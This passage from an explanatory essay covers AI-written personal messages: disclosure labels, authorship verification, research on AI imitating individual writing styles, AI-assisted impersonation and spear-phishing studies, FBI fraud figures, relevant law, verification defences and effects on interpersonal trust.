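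A stronger proposal would regulate the software rather than senders. If a messaging app's own AI wrote a message, the app could label it automatically, and no official would have to read anything. The EU's code already encourages companies to let users add a visible label, and this proposal would make the label compulsory. But Maya could avoid it by copying her apology from a separate chatbot. The labels would then mostly appear on messages from people who had used the built-in tool openly, and unless they gave more detail, Tom couldn't tell from a label whether AI had corrected one sentence or written the whole message.

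The reasons not to regulate AI-written messages that a person sends seem stronger than the reasons to regulate them, but they don't apply to messages an agent sends by itself. When an agent writes to Tom by itself, nobody has endorsed the words, and its provider can build in a disclosure without inspecting anyone's correspondence. EU law makes roughly this distinction. A harder case is a manager who clicks "approve" on a condolence note she hasn't opened. A regulator couldn't distinguish it from a note she had properly reviewed without intruding, but the software could at least require her to open the draft before sending it as her own.

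## How well AI can copy one person's writing style

Even where no law requires a label, Tom may notice that a message doesn't sound like Maya. An ordinary chatbot has never seen how she writes, so its drafts may well reveal that she used AI. If she gives it her old messages, it can try to copy her style, but how well it seems to succeed depends a good deal on who or what judges the copy.

### What software measures

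Maya's use of words like "dinner" and "Friday" depends more on her subject than on her style. Function words such as "the", "but" and "which" are better evidence of style, because people need them for every subject and choose among them largely by habit. Software can also measure punctuation, sentence length, variety of vocabulary, and short runs of letters or words. People differ a lot on some of these measures. In *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), the bloggers' average sentence length ranged from 8.4 to 24.1 words.

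A common way to compare two sets of word counts is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the words occur in the same proportions and 0 when the texts share none of them. Suppose Maya uses "but", "which" and "just" 12, 2 and 9 times per thousand words, and the rates in a new batch of emails are 10, 3 and 8. The similarity is:

(12×10 + 2×3 + 9×8) / (√(12² + 2² + 9²) × √(10² + 3² + 8²)) ≈ 0.99

If another friend's rates are 4, 9 and 3, her similarity to Maya is only 0.60. Real systems count many more words (Sawant used 60).

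Counting how often a writer uses a word or punctuation mark may not show how they use it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes a murder case in which the killer sent emails posing as his dead wife. He copied her frequent semicolons, but forensic linguists saw that she had used them for a different grammatical purpose.

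Newer systems learn which features of a text to measure. LUAR, a neural network trained on millions of Reddit posts, turns a text into a list of numbers and is trained to produce similar lists for texts by the same person. Software can compare two lists with the same cosine formula. The lists capture more than word counts do, but it is hard to say which writing habits they reflect.

### Ways to steer a model towards one writer

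The simplest method is to describe the style to the model. The software in *Who Owns the Text?* used GPT-4o to reduce a short writing sample to five characteristics, such as tone and formality, and added them to each request for a suggestion. A user can also paste samples into the prompt and ask the model to match them.

With retrieval, the software searches an archive of past messages for ones relevant to the current conversation and adds them to the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on the person's writing.

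Fine-tuning and retrieval seem to be good at different things. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, tested both on ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning worked better for everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, and retrieval helped more with questions about the volunteer's opinions. Combining the two worked best.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) note in *Catch Me If You Can?* that ordinary users can adjust Claude's tone, voice and formality, but the researchers doubt that a few settings can capture a personal style. More ambitious tools have been built for email. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that learns a user's communication preferences and lets them reuse an approach that worked before. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, also called Panza,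 that combines fine-tuning with retrieval. It can run on the user's own laptop and plug into Gmail, so the emails need not go to an AI company. Its makers found that fewer than 100 emails were enough for a convincing imitation.

A message archive also contains other people's words. The archive used in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) held 434,085 messages from conversations with 2,949 people, and its owner had written only 39% of them. A user who connects such an archive to an AI assistant therefore shares other people's messages too. Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants now make these connections, and that the strongest public objection to one release was that the other people in the conversations had never agreed to it.

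### How authorship verification works

Authorship verification is a statistical test of whether the same person wrote two texts. Suppose Tom gets a long email in Maya's name and doubts that she wrote it. An analyst could proceed like this:

1. Collect writing that is certainly Maya's, preferably other emails.
2. Hide words that mainly reveal the subject, for example by replacing each noun with a label meaning "noun". (Some methods skip this.)
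3. Compare the doubtful email with Maya's writing and calculate a similarity score. Say it is 0.80.
4. Make the same comparison for many pairs of texts whose authors are known, and see how often scores close to 0.80 occur.
5. Divide the rate for pairs by one author by the rate for pairs by different authors.

If 12% of same-author pairs and 3% of different-author pairs score close to 0.80, the result is:

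likelihood ratio = 0.12 / 0.03 = 4

The score is four times as likely if Maya wrote the email as if someone else did. The probability that she wrote it also depends on the other evidence. If Tom thought the chances were even before seeing the score, the odds are now 4 to 1 that she wrote it, or 80%. If the email came from an unfamiliar address and he had put the odds at 3 to 1 against her, they become 4 to 3 in her favour, or 57%. Analysts often report the logarithm of the ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours the same author, negative when it favours different authors, and zero when it favours neither.

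The different-author pairs normally come from people who weren't trying to sound like each other. An AI copying Maya might score close to 0.80 much more often than a stranger would, say 9% of the time. The ratio for Maya against the imitation would then be only 0.12 / 0.09, or about 1.3. So a test that separates people well could still be poor at catching imitations, and researchers have to try it on imitations to find out.

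LUAR, like detectors and watermarks, works better with more text. In Sawant's tests, it scored a same-author pair higher than a different-author pair 76% of the time when each side was a single blog post, averaging about 200 words, and 96% of the time when each side had five posts.

### Everyday writers and five samples

In September 2025, Wang and colleagues published a large test of the method most people could use, which is pasting samples into a chatbot. They used writing by 400 people: 150 employees of the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. An AI model received five samples of a person's writing and a neutral summary of another of their texts, and had to write that text in their style. Verification models then predicted whether the imitation and the real text had the same author. On pairs of human texts, these models were about 90% accurate.

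The researchers also gave four of the six AI models the summary without any samples. The table shows how often the verification models accepted the generated text as the target's work, averaged over those four.

| Type of text | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94% | 96% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Reddit posts | 53% | 61% |
| Blog posts | 9% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that AI can partly imitate structured writing such as news and email but struggles with informal writing. The results without writing samples, in the left-hand column, suggest a more cautious reading. A model that had seen none of a person's emails still passed as that person 85% of the time, so the verification models must have relied heavily on the topic or on features common to business email. Samples of the person's writing raised the pass rate by only about 11 percentage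 points for emails, 8 for Reddit and 10 for blogs. Giving the AI up to ten samples made little further difference.

### Imitations that failed verification

In a March 2026 study, Zeng and Nini removed the advantage that a familiar subject gives an imitation. They had GPT-4o rewrite a text by one person in the styles of many others, so every imitation in a set had the same content. The people imitated were writers of emails, text messages and tweets. The researchers tried four kinds of prompt, from a one-sentence instruction to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them, and tested the results with six verification methods.

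The log-likelihood ratios were mostly negative, so the methods generally rejected the imitations. Elaborate prompts worked no better overall than the single-sentence prompt. Results were most decisive for tweets and least decisive for emails. One of the six methods, AdHominem, often gave scores near zero, which are inconclusive.

Some methods even rejected AI imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini found that the AI's texts had a more varied, less repetitive vocabulary than human ones, which is a likely reason. GPT-4o apparently didn't reuse phrases as often as people do. Zeng and Nini also suspect that LUAR and another neural method were partly detecting AI text in general. If so, a rejection may mean that a message sounds machine-written, not that it sounds unlike Maya.

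LUAR's rejection rate for emails was 69% higher for imitations than for texts by other people. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most 59% of the other people's emails (1 / 1.69), which is an unimpressive baseline.

Zeng and Nini's study covers only simple prompting, and they expect fine-tuning to be a harder test. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) cites research that found stronger automated attacks deceived verification systems considerably more often.

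### Six newer models

Gupta and Ishihara's own comparison, published in November 2026, tested models available the previous winter. The models tried to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen from more than 2,000 because their style was the most consistent. Each model read three of a person's reviews, about 2,100 words, and wrote a new one about a different type of product. The researchers used two prompts, a short one and one with more guidance and a ban on copying sentences or phrases from the samples.

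The researchers measured style with LUAR, using cosine distance (1 minus the similarity). The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. The researchers counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the samples was below 0.265, the value that best separated the two groups. They also counted how many sentences in the imitations exactly matched sentences in the samples.

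| Model | Imitations that succeeded | Identical sentences (short prompt / longer prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 / 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 / 47 |

The last column makes Gemini's success look much less impressive. When the researchers compared one half of each person's real reviews with the other half, they found 58 identical sentences in total. Gemini reused more than ten times as many, even when told not to. Most of the other models repeated less than the reviewers did, which fits Zeng and Nini's finding about repetition. To sound like Maya, an AI would have to reuse her favourite phrases about as often as she does.

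Gupta and Ishihara also found that five of the six models most closely imitated people whose own reviews were most alike. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Most people are less consistent than these 100 reviewers, so the success rates would probably be lower for them.

Sawant's results help explain why a model can respond to samples and still fail. He had a small open model imitate 50 bloggers using a style description, five samples, or samples combined with examples of styles to avoid, and compared these drafts with ones made without any personal information. LUAR could usually identify which drafts had the same target, so the personal information had an effect. But with every method, the drafts scored only about 0.50 for similarity to the target's real writing, lower than the 0.63 between two unrelated bloggers. The drafts varied with the target but also had a strong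 style in common.

He also found a reason to distrust tools that grade their own imitations. An AI judge listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked the drafts for them. Drafts made from a style description had 54% of the traits, but the bloggers' own posts had only 43%. The description and the checklist both came from an AI summarising the same person's posts, so the drafts probably scored higher because they followed instructions. An assistant's report of a close match therefore doesn't prove that the user's friends would agree.

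### What fine-tuning changes

The best evidence that these failures aren't permanent comes from literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and AI models imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. When the AI worked from instructions and examples, readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human imitations, while other readers had no clear preference on style.

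The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. Now the trained readers judged the AI passage closer to the author's style about 74% of the time, and the other readers about 80%. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author.

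Maya hasn't published several books, though Chakrabarty and colleagues found little connection between the amount of an author's text and the quality of the imitation. They also compared the AI with other imitators rather than the authors themselves, and their readers didn't know the authors personally. The study does show that further training can largely remove a model's usual style, which prompting had failed to do.

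### Tests with people who know the writer

Friends know things about a person that no verification program does. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people had three-minute text chats with someone they knew or with an AI imitating that person, then judged which it was.

| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| Best prompted model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 25% |
| Small fine-tuned model | 42% |
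| Small fine-tuned model with a store of the person's memories | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

Participants knew that they might be talking to an AI. They wrongly rejected the real person 29% of the time and accepted the best imitation as real 44% of the time. A verdict of "real" was therefore only 1.6 times (0.71 / 0.44) as likely for the real person as for the imitation. If both were equally common, a friend who said "that's really her" would be right about 61% of the time.

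How often participants texted the person mattered more than how close they were. Even siblings and good friends had trouble if they rarely texted each other. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties, who are probably more alert to AI than most people.

Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder by putting a real person and an impersonator in the same chat. When the impersonator was also human and everyone knew each other, the questioner picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which could easily be luck. Those who guessed wrong still reported 72% confidence on average. The rules limited participants, who had to discuss an assigned problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and couldn't test each other with unrelated personal questions.

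Wellyanto and colleagues then built an AI imitation of one of the paper's authors from his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends and colleagues mistook the AI for him in 7 of 10 rounds when the alternative was a human friend impersonating him. They correctly identified the author in 13 of 20 rounds when he was compared with the AI. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the researchers treat both as only suggestive.

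### Three kinds of success

In Guo and colleagues' study, seven friends of at least three years and five strangers, who had only a basic profile, ranked the volunteer's real answers alongside AI versions. The friends put the real answers first most often, while the strangers ranked some AI answers above them. The study tested only one person's style, but the difference makes sense because strangers can judge only whether an answer sounds like something such a person might say, and the real answer may not be the most plausible.

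A friend can also check facts, opinions and habits. If a message apologised to Tom for missing his Thursday dinner, he would know at once that something was wrong, but a verification program would not detect the error. Tom is unlikely to notice that Maya has used "which" three times as often as usual. The program can count this, though it needs far more text than most friends send at once.

An imitation can therefore fail a statistical test and still deceive the person who receives it. Zeng and Nini didn't use human judges, so their results can't show that Tom would be safe. Gupta and Ishihara note that even the models that did badly in their comparison could deceive real recipients, who may not look closely at style. Most people don't suspect AI unless something prompts them to, so Tom might not make even the checks he could.

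### Whether the results still hold

All these figures come from models that are now old. Gupta and Ishihara used the newest commercial ones, in a comparison they ran between December 2025 and January 2026. Zeng and Nini used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Wellyanto and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has been withdrawn. The models fine-tuned by Guo and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues were small even for their time.

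Newer models may not be better at copying a person's style. GPT 5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4o but still never passed Gupta and Ishihara's test, perhaps because companies train their chatbots to write in a consistent house style. Prompting may therefore still fail with models newer than those tested. The results with friends are more likely to be out of date, because even the weak models tested did fairly well.

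One of the friends' best ways to detect the AI has probably become less reliable too. Shi and colleagues found that participants reliably exposed the AI by asking about recent events, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, or where the other person was at that moment. Those models had no access to current information, but an assistant that can search the web and read Maya's calendar could answer both kinds of question.

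## Impersonation and fraud in a copied style

Maya could use an AI that copies her style to answer her messages faster. Her former flatmate, who still has years of her texts, could use the same AI to write to Tom as Maya and ask him for $400. The flatmate's message would be an impersonation, meaning text sent as if from a particular person who did not authorise it. Its purpose would be to make Tom believe Maya is asking for the money.

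AI ghostwriting can involve the same words as impersonation. If Maya had a chatbot write the loan request and sent it herself, Tom would be wrong about who wrote it but right about who wanted the money and would owe it to him. When the flatmate sends it, Tom is wrong about the borrower as well.

A friend who posts a spoof of Maya's texts in a group chat without her permission isn't impersonating her if everyone understands that it's a joke. Impersonation also doesn't require copying a person's style. Someone else who texts "Hi, it's Maya, this is my new number" is impersonating her, even though the message doesn't sound like anyone in particular.

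Consent can also be partial, as Christian's was to the letters Cyrano sent during the siege. Suppose Maya let an AI agent handle her invitations, and it misread one of her notes and asked Tom for a loan. She authorised the agent but not the request. This seems closer to an employee exceeding his authority than to impersonation, since nobody set out to deceive Tom. But Tom would be just as wrong about what Maya wants as if someone had impersonated her.

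### How much a familiar style adds

People copied each other's texting style before language models existed. Gupta and Ishihara mention the cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages as their victims and imitated small features of the victims' writing to mislead investigators. Style presumably mattered a lot because friends and family knew how the victims wrote.

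A fraudster may need only one quick action from someone who barely knows the supposed sender. In phishing, the fraudster sends a message to get the recipient to open a link or give something away. Spear phishing targets a particular person. A plausible channel, private context, urgency or a familiar style can make such a message more credible.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write eight spear phishing emails for each of 180 US workers, using details the workers had supplied. The workers knew the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was, said what they would do with it, and explained what made their highest- and lowest-rated emails more or less convincing. The table shows what they mentioned in 701 explanations.

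| What participants mentioned | Share of explanations | Mentions that counted in the email's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with their own work | 46% | 67% |
| Tone and style | 46% | 47% |
| The action requested | 23% | 24% |
| The apparent sender | 21% | 42% |
| Urgency | 12% | 52% |
| The channel | 9% | 6% |

The researchers asked for reasons in favour and reasons against equally often, so a figure near 50% in the last column means a feature helped about as often as it hurt. Urgency was near 50%, as some people thought a deadline made an email more realistic and others took it as a warning sign.

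Participants mentioned style as often as context, but it was less of an advantage. One found a casual email believable because that tone was "typical of our office", while others distrusted flattery and stock phrases. The channel may still matter despite its low figure, since people seem to notice it mainly when it is wrong, as when a document arrives by email in an office that shares everything on Teams. Style may work similarly, with a good match mostly preventing suspicion.

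In this study, though, "style" means a tone that suits the workplace, not one person's way of writing. None of the emails claimed to come from the coworker the participant had named, so nobody could compare the writing with a colleague's real emails. The phishing experiments described here don't measure what a copied style adds, which would require sending the same request in a known person's name, through the same channel, with and without that person's style.

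Participants were more likely to say they would open the link when the AI had more information about them. They said so for 31.9% of emails when the AI was given only their workplace, about 36% when it was also given their name and job, and 43.0% when it was given details of a coworker and a shared project. Mentioning the coworker may account for the last increase. Among emails written with those details, participants said they would open the link in 142 of the 300 that mentioned the coworker (47%), but in only 12 of the 58 that didn't (21%). The AI chose which emails mentioned the coworker, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

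Wrong details did harm. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans".

Even a convincing style should not reassure Tom much, and he would learn much more by asking Maya herself. Suppose the request for $400 comes from an unfamiliar number, and Tom thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Maya sent it. If he then decides that it sounds like her, and he judges as well as the people Shi and colleagues tested, the odds that she sent it rise from 1:9 to 1.6:9, which is only about 15%.

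### Experiments with AI-written phishing

The largest test of AI-written spear phishing took place at a university with 7,741 employees. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) assigned 3,310 employees to receive an email that an AI had personalised from public information. An experienced researcher wrote personalised emails for another 100, spending about seven minutes on each. Everyone else was due to get a generic email, written by either a person or an AI. The staff knew from a briefing that a phishing exercise was coming, but not exactly when.

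The table compares this study with two smaller ones.

| Study | What it measured | Personalised by AI | Personalised by people | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 staff | Clicks on delivered emails | 10.4% | 24.2% | About 4% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 participants | Clicks | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Brigham Young University pilot, 25 volunteers | Messages people said they would click on | 28% | 21.3% | Not tested |

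Czybik and colleagues put the first figure at 10.0%, because for that group alone they also counted emails that never arrived. They conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because the researchers had found nothing online about most of the people who got a generic email, and these people may differ from the rest. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information. Click rates in six small subgroups of these people ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged roughly 6%. Personalisation less than doubled that average, which is still a clear effect.

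The human expert did far better than the AI, even allowing for the small number of emails. But the AI's emails cost about $0.03 each, so a fraudster could accept a lower success rate. The study used fairly small models that run on private hardware, and stronger models might do better.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI did as well as human experts at writing phishing emails, and that AI with human help had about the same success rate (56%). The study had only 101 people in four groups, so each rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. It shows convincingly that the targeted emails beat the control emails, but not that AI and experts are equally good.

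*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports the Brigham Young pilot. Each of 25 volunteers ranked 12 printed text messages by how likely they would be to click the link, and marked where they would stop clicking. GPT-4 wrote six of the messages, and students who had studied phishing wrote the other six under time pressure. The difference between 28% and 21.3% was not statistically significant. The topic of the message mattered more. Volunteers said they would click on 38% of messages about their jobs but fewer than 20% of those about hobbies or social media posts.

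The volunteers also guessed which messages AI had written, and were right 52% of the time. They missed at least one strong clue. According to Paubox's summary of the journal version of the study, 66% of the AI messages contained emojis, compared with 2% of the human ones.

### What official loss figures show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Its two categories closest to impersonation in writing are business email compromise and government impersonation. In business email compromise, criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier, or take over a real business account, to redirect a payment. In government impersonation, they pose as an official or agency. Romance fraud is also relevant, though the criminal often invents the lover instead of impersonating a real person.

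| Type of crime in 2025 | Complaints | Losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7.1 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19.0 million |
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | 22,364 | $893 million |

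About 1% of losses from the first two types are labeled as involving AI, but the true share is probably higher. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, analysts applied the label only when the person complaining mentioned AI. Someone who paid a false invoice has little reason to know what wrote the email. Some complaints may also mention AI for other reasons, such as an investment scam that promised profits from AI.

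The figures don't separate AI-written text from cloned voices either. More importantly, they can't show how much AI added to fraud, because some of the same criminals would have sent their emails without it. They also can't be compared with earlier years, because the FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, according to its comparison tables for older victims. Losses from government impersonation among people aged 60 and over roughly doubled, from $208 million in 2024 to $413 million in 2025, but the figures don't show whether AI was a cause.

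### The impersonated US officials

In May 2025, the FBI warned that people had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials or people they knew. According to Gov1's summary of the warning, the impostors built rapport, then tried to get into the targets' personal accounts, partly by steering them to other platforms. They could then use a compromised account to reach its owner's contacts. The FBI did not immediately say how many people had received the messages (Vicens, 2025, *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*).

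In July 2025, a State Department cable described an impostor who had posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor reportedly used AI to imitate Rubio's writing style as well as his voice.

By December 2025, the FBI had traced impersonation of senior US officials back to 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) reports that those impersonated included White House and Cabinet-level officials, state officials and members of Congress, and that the targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) reports that the impostors discussed current events, asked about US policy, proposed meetings with high-ranking officials,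 and requested personal documents or money.

It is unclear how much AI writing contributed to this. Data Privacy and Security Insider describes the texts as AI-generated, but the FBI's May warning applied that description only to the voice messages. A short text from a supposed official takes little skill to write, and many recipients would not have known the official's texting style. The voice and the official's name may well have done most to convince them. The case also shows why an impostor might begin with small talk, since a person who has already discussed the news with "the senator" may be less wary when a request arrives.

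### What the law forbids

Fraud law generally applies the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the lie. The US wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers dishonest false representations made to gain something or cause someone a loss. Maya's flatmate would probably break either law by posing as Maya to ask Tom for the $400, even if the message sounded nothing like her. US identity theft law can also apply when someone uses another person's name to commit a crime. Pretending to be a US federal official to obtain money or documents is an offence in itself.

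The law is patchier when the impostor doesn't want money. Suppose the flatmate insults Tom in Maya's name to end her friendship with him. California makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online without their consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, which could cover this message. In places without such a law, Maya might have to rely on harassment or defamation law, which may not cover a single unpleasant text.

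The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids posing as a government body or a business, or misrepresenting a connection with one. It lets the agency seek refunds and civil penalties in court, which makes it useful against organised fraud. The rule as first adopted could cover an email impersonating a chief executive, but not one impersonating Maya, who is a private individual. In 2024 the agency proposed extending the rule to cover the impersonation of private individuals.

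Enforcing any of these laws requires finding the impostor, who may be in another country. They also concern deception, so they give Maya little help if a company openly sells an imitation of her.

### Whether anyone owns a style

Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people object to certain commercial uses of their name or likeness. California's statute covers the use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness to advertise or sell things without consent, but it doesn't list writing style. Copyright protects a writer's text but generally not their style. A company could therefore sell an email tool that writes in short, dry sentences like a famous columnist's, but it would take a much larger risk by putting her name on it.

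An imitation that repeats whole sentences from a person's writing samples may infringe copyright, though one that copies only their rhythm and vocabulary would not. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations often repeated whole sentences in Gupta and Ishihara's comparison.

There are good reasons not to let people own a style. Writers learn by imitating other writers, and many people write in similar ways, so a court would struggle to say where one person's style ends. An owner could also use the right to stop parody. But these reasons date from when a good imitation took skill and time. Fine-tuning has made convincing imitations of published authors cheap, which makes it easier to compete with a writer in her own style. Whether the law should respond is a question more about writers' livelihoods than about deception.

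Grammarly's "Expert Review" feature offered AI-generated advice on a user's draft under the names of real writers and experts who had not agreed to take part. In *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants* (2026), the journalist Maureen Ryan objected that such companies leave it to the people they harm to restrain them. Grammarly's parent company withdrew the feature in March 2026 amid complaints and a lawsuit.

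Expert Review doesn't fit the definition of impersonation very well. The experts hadn't consented, but most users presumably understood that software had written the comments. A user might still have believed that the experts had approved the feature or been paid for it. US trademark law can address such false beliefs about endorsement separately from the right of publicity.

When a company attaches people's names to a product it sells and they can't check the advice, they could lose some of their reputation if the advice is bad and some of their income if it is good. These conditions weaken the comparison a defender of the feature could make to teachers, who have always told students what a famous writer would think of a paragraph. A defender could also say that a company may refer to people's published work.

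If the company had kept the same advice but replaced each name with a description such as "an investigative reporter", most of the legal objection based on names would have disappeared, although the software would still have drawn on the same people's work in the same way. The law would have stopped the company from selling a writer's name but not from imitating her approach.

Grammarly's parent company, now called Superhuman, bought the AI detection company GPTZero in June. The two companies want to build the internet's "authenticity layer", according to *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero* (Nichols, 2026).

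### Defences that don't depend on the prose

Detecting AI writing is a poor way to catch an impostor, because many honest people use AI for their emails and a fraudster can write without it. Authorship verification needs more text than a typical request contains. A recipient would do better to check who is asking and what they want.

The simplest check is for the recipient to confirm the request through a second channel they choose independently. If Tom gets a message asking for money, he can call Maya on the number he already has. He shouldn't use a number in the message or treat an incoming call as confirmation, because the impostor may control both. The people who posed as US officials also sent voice messages and invited their targets to move to another app.

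Shared memories are less reliable because the flatmate has Maya's messages, and anyone who has broken into her account can search it for the name of the restaurant where she and Tom last had dinner. An agreed password is better, as long as they never wrote it in a message.

Nobody wants to confirm every text by phone. Calling is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

p × L > c

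Calling to check a request is worthwhile when the chance that the request is false, multiplied by the loss if it is, exceeds the cost of the call. The average complaint about business email compromise in 2025 involved a loss of about $123,000. If a call takes $10 worth of someone's time and reliably exposes an impostor, it is worth making for a payment of that size even if the chance of fraud is 1 in 12,000. For a request to borrow $400, the chance would have to be above 1 in 40. An apology that asks for nothing hardly needs checking for fraud, although a false one could still hurt both Maya and Tom.

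Training can help people remember to check. The University of South Florida (2025) reports three experiments in which thousands of students received simulated phishing emails. People learned better when everyone got feedback afterwards, including those who hadn't clicked. But about one in ten of the university staff in Czybik and colleagues' study still clicked on an AI-personalised email soon after a briefing on phishing.

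Workplaces also need people to report suspicious messages so that others can be warned, and personalisation may make people less likely to report them. In Francia and colleagues' survey of US workers, 37% of those who wouldn't open the link in the least personalised emails chose to report them, compared with 28% for the most personalised emails, which more people simply deleted.

Czybik and colleagues also recommend limiting the personal information publicly available online. That would make targeting harder, but their own results don't strongly support it. People with the most public information clicked on only 6.3% of the AI's personalised emails, about half the rate of people with less. The researchers think the emails became less focused when the AI had too much material.

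Signed messages are a more technical defence. Maya's software would hold a secret key and use it to compute a signature from the text of each message. Tom's software would check the signature with a matching public key, and the check would fail if anyone had changed a single letter. The flatmate could not produce a valid signature without Maya's key, even with a perfect copy of her style.

Tom would first have to be sure that the public key was hers, perhaps by comparing it with her in person. A signature also can't protect him if someone steals her unlocked phone. Many email systems already run a related check on the organisation an email comes from, but this confirms only the web domain, so a fraudster who registers a similar-looking domain can pass it.

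A valid signature proves only that someone or something used Maya's key. If her AI agent has access to the key, the agent's messages will carry her signature whether or not she has read them.

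## Trust between people when AI writing is common

Even when Tom is sure who sent a message, he has to decide how much to believe it. If many of his friends write with chatbots, he may start to doubt the ones who don't.

### The replicant effect

Some of the earliest evidence on how AI writing affects trust comes from three experiments with Airbnb profiles, which Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues reported in 2019. Participants trusted hosts less when they believed AI had written the hosts' profiles, but only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. In that case, they distrusted both hosts whose profiles were labeled as AI-written and hosts they merely suspected of using AI. The researchers called this the replicant effect. Kadoma and colleagues cite later studies that found it in chats, online dating and email.

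The mixture may matter because AI use distinguishes one host from another only if some hosts don't use it. If 40% of cold people and 20% of warm people use AI for personal messages, learning that a sender used AI halves the odds that the sender is warm. If the figures rise to 95% and 90%, the odds fall by only about 5%.

At the same time, unaided writing would become better evidence of warmth. Learning that someone wrote without AI raises the odds of warmth by a third at the lower rates of AI use (80% / 60%) and doubles them at the higher rates (10% / 5%), but the sender would need some way to prove they hadn't used AI.

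If this explanation is right, distrust of AI users should fade once nearly everyone uses AI. That hasn't happened yet, and most of what people read now is a mixture of human and AI writing. The explanation covers only what AI use reveals about a person's character. If all of Tom's friends had chatbots write their apologies, he would have no reason to trust Maya less than the others, but he would learn little from any of the apologies.

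### From one message to the next

Cao and Li tested whether suspicion carries over to later messages. Their paper, *The sequential replicant effect in interpersonal sincerity*, appeared in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026. Lee (2026) summarises it in Korean in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*. In one experiment, 546 people in China played an instructor who receives an apology from a student. In the other, 561 people played a teacher who receives a thank-you letter. Most were students aged 18 to 24. The message came with a clear cue that AI had been involved, an ambiguous cue or no cue.

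Participants rated messages with a cue as less sincere, and clearer cues lowered the ratings further. After excluding variation explained by the experiments' other factors, the cues accounted for about 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings for the apology and 9% for the thank-you letter. These are fairly large effects for a hint about how someone wrote a message.

Some participants had also watched a 90-second video about AI use in everyday conversation. They were more suspicious of the next message, although it had no AI cue, and their suspicion made it seem less sincere. In the thank-you experiment, suspicion also made them less willing to return the gratitude.

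So people can become suspicious of a sender who has given them no reason to be. But Lee describes this extra suspicion among people who had seen the video, so it may take an explicit reminder to produce it, rather than just one AI-sounding apology. The effect may also be brief. News about AI writing is common, yet the people whom Zhu and Molnar told nothing about AI judged Alex as if Alex had written every word. If reminders had a lasting effect, those readers should have been warier. Cao and Li's participants were also playing a role, and may be slower to doubt a real friend.

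### What suspicion could cost people who write unaided

Zhu and Molnar's formula gives a rough idea of what is at stake for someone who never uses AI. The gap between a known AI user and a known unaided writer was 1.33 standard deviations, so an unaided writer loses:

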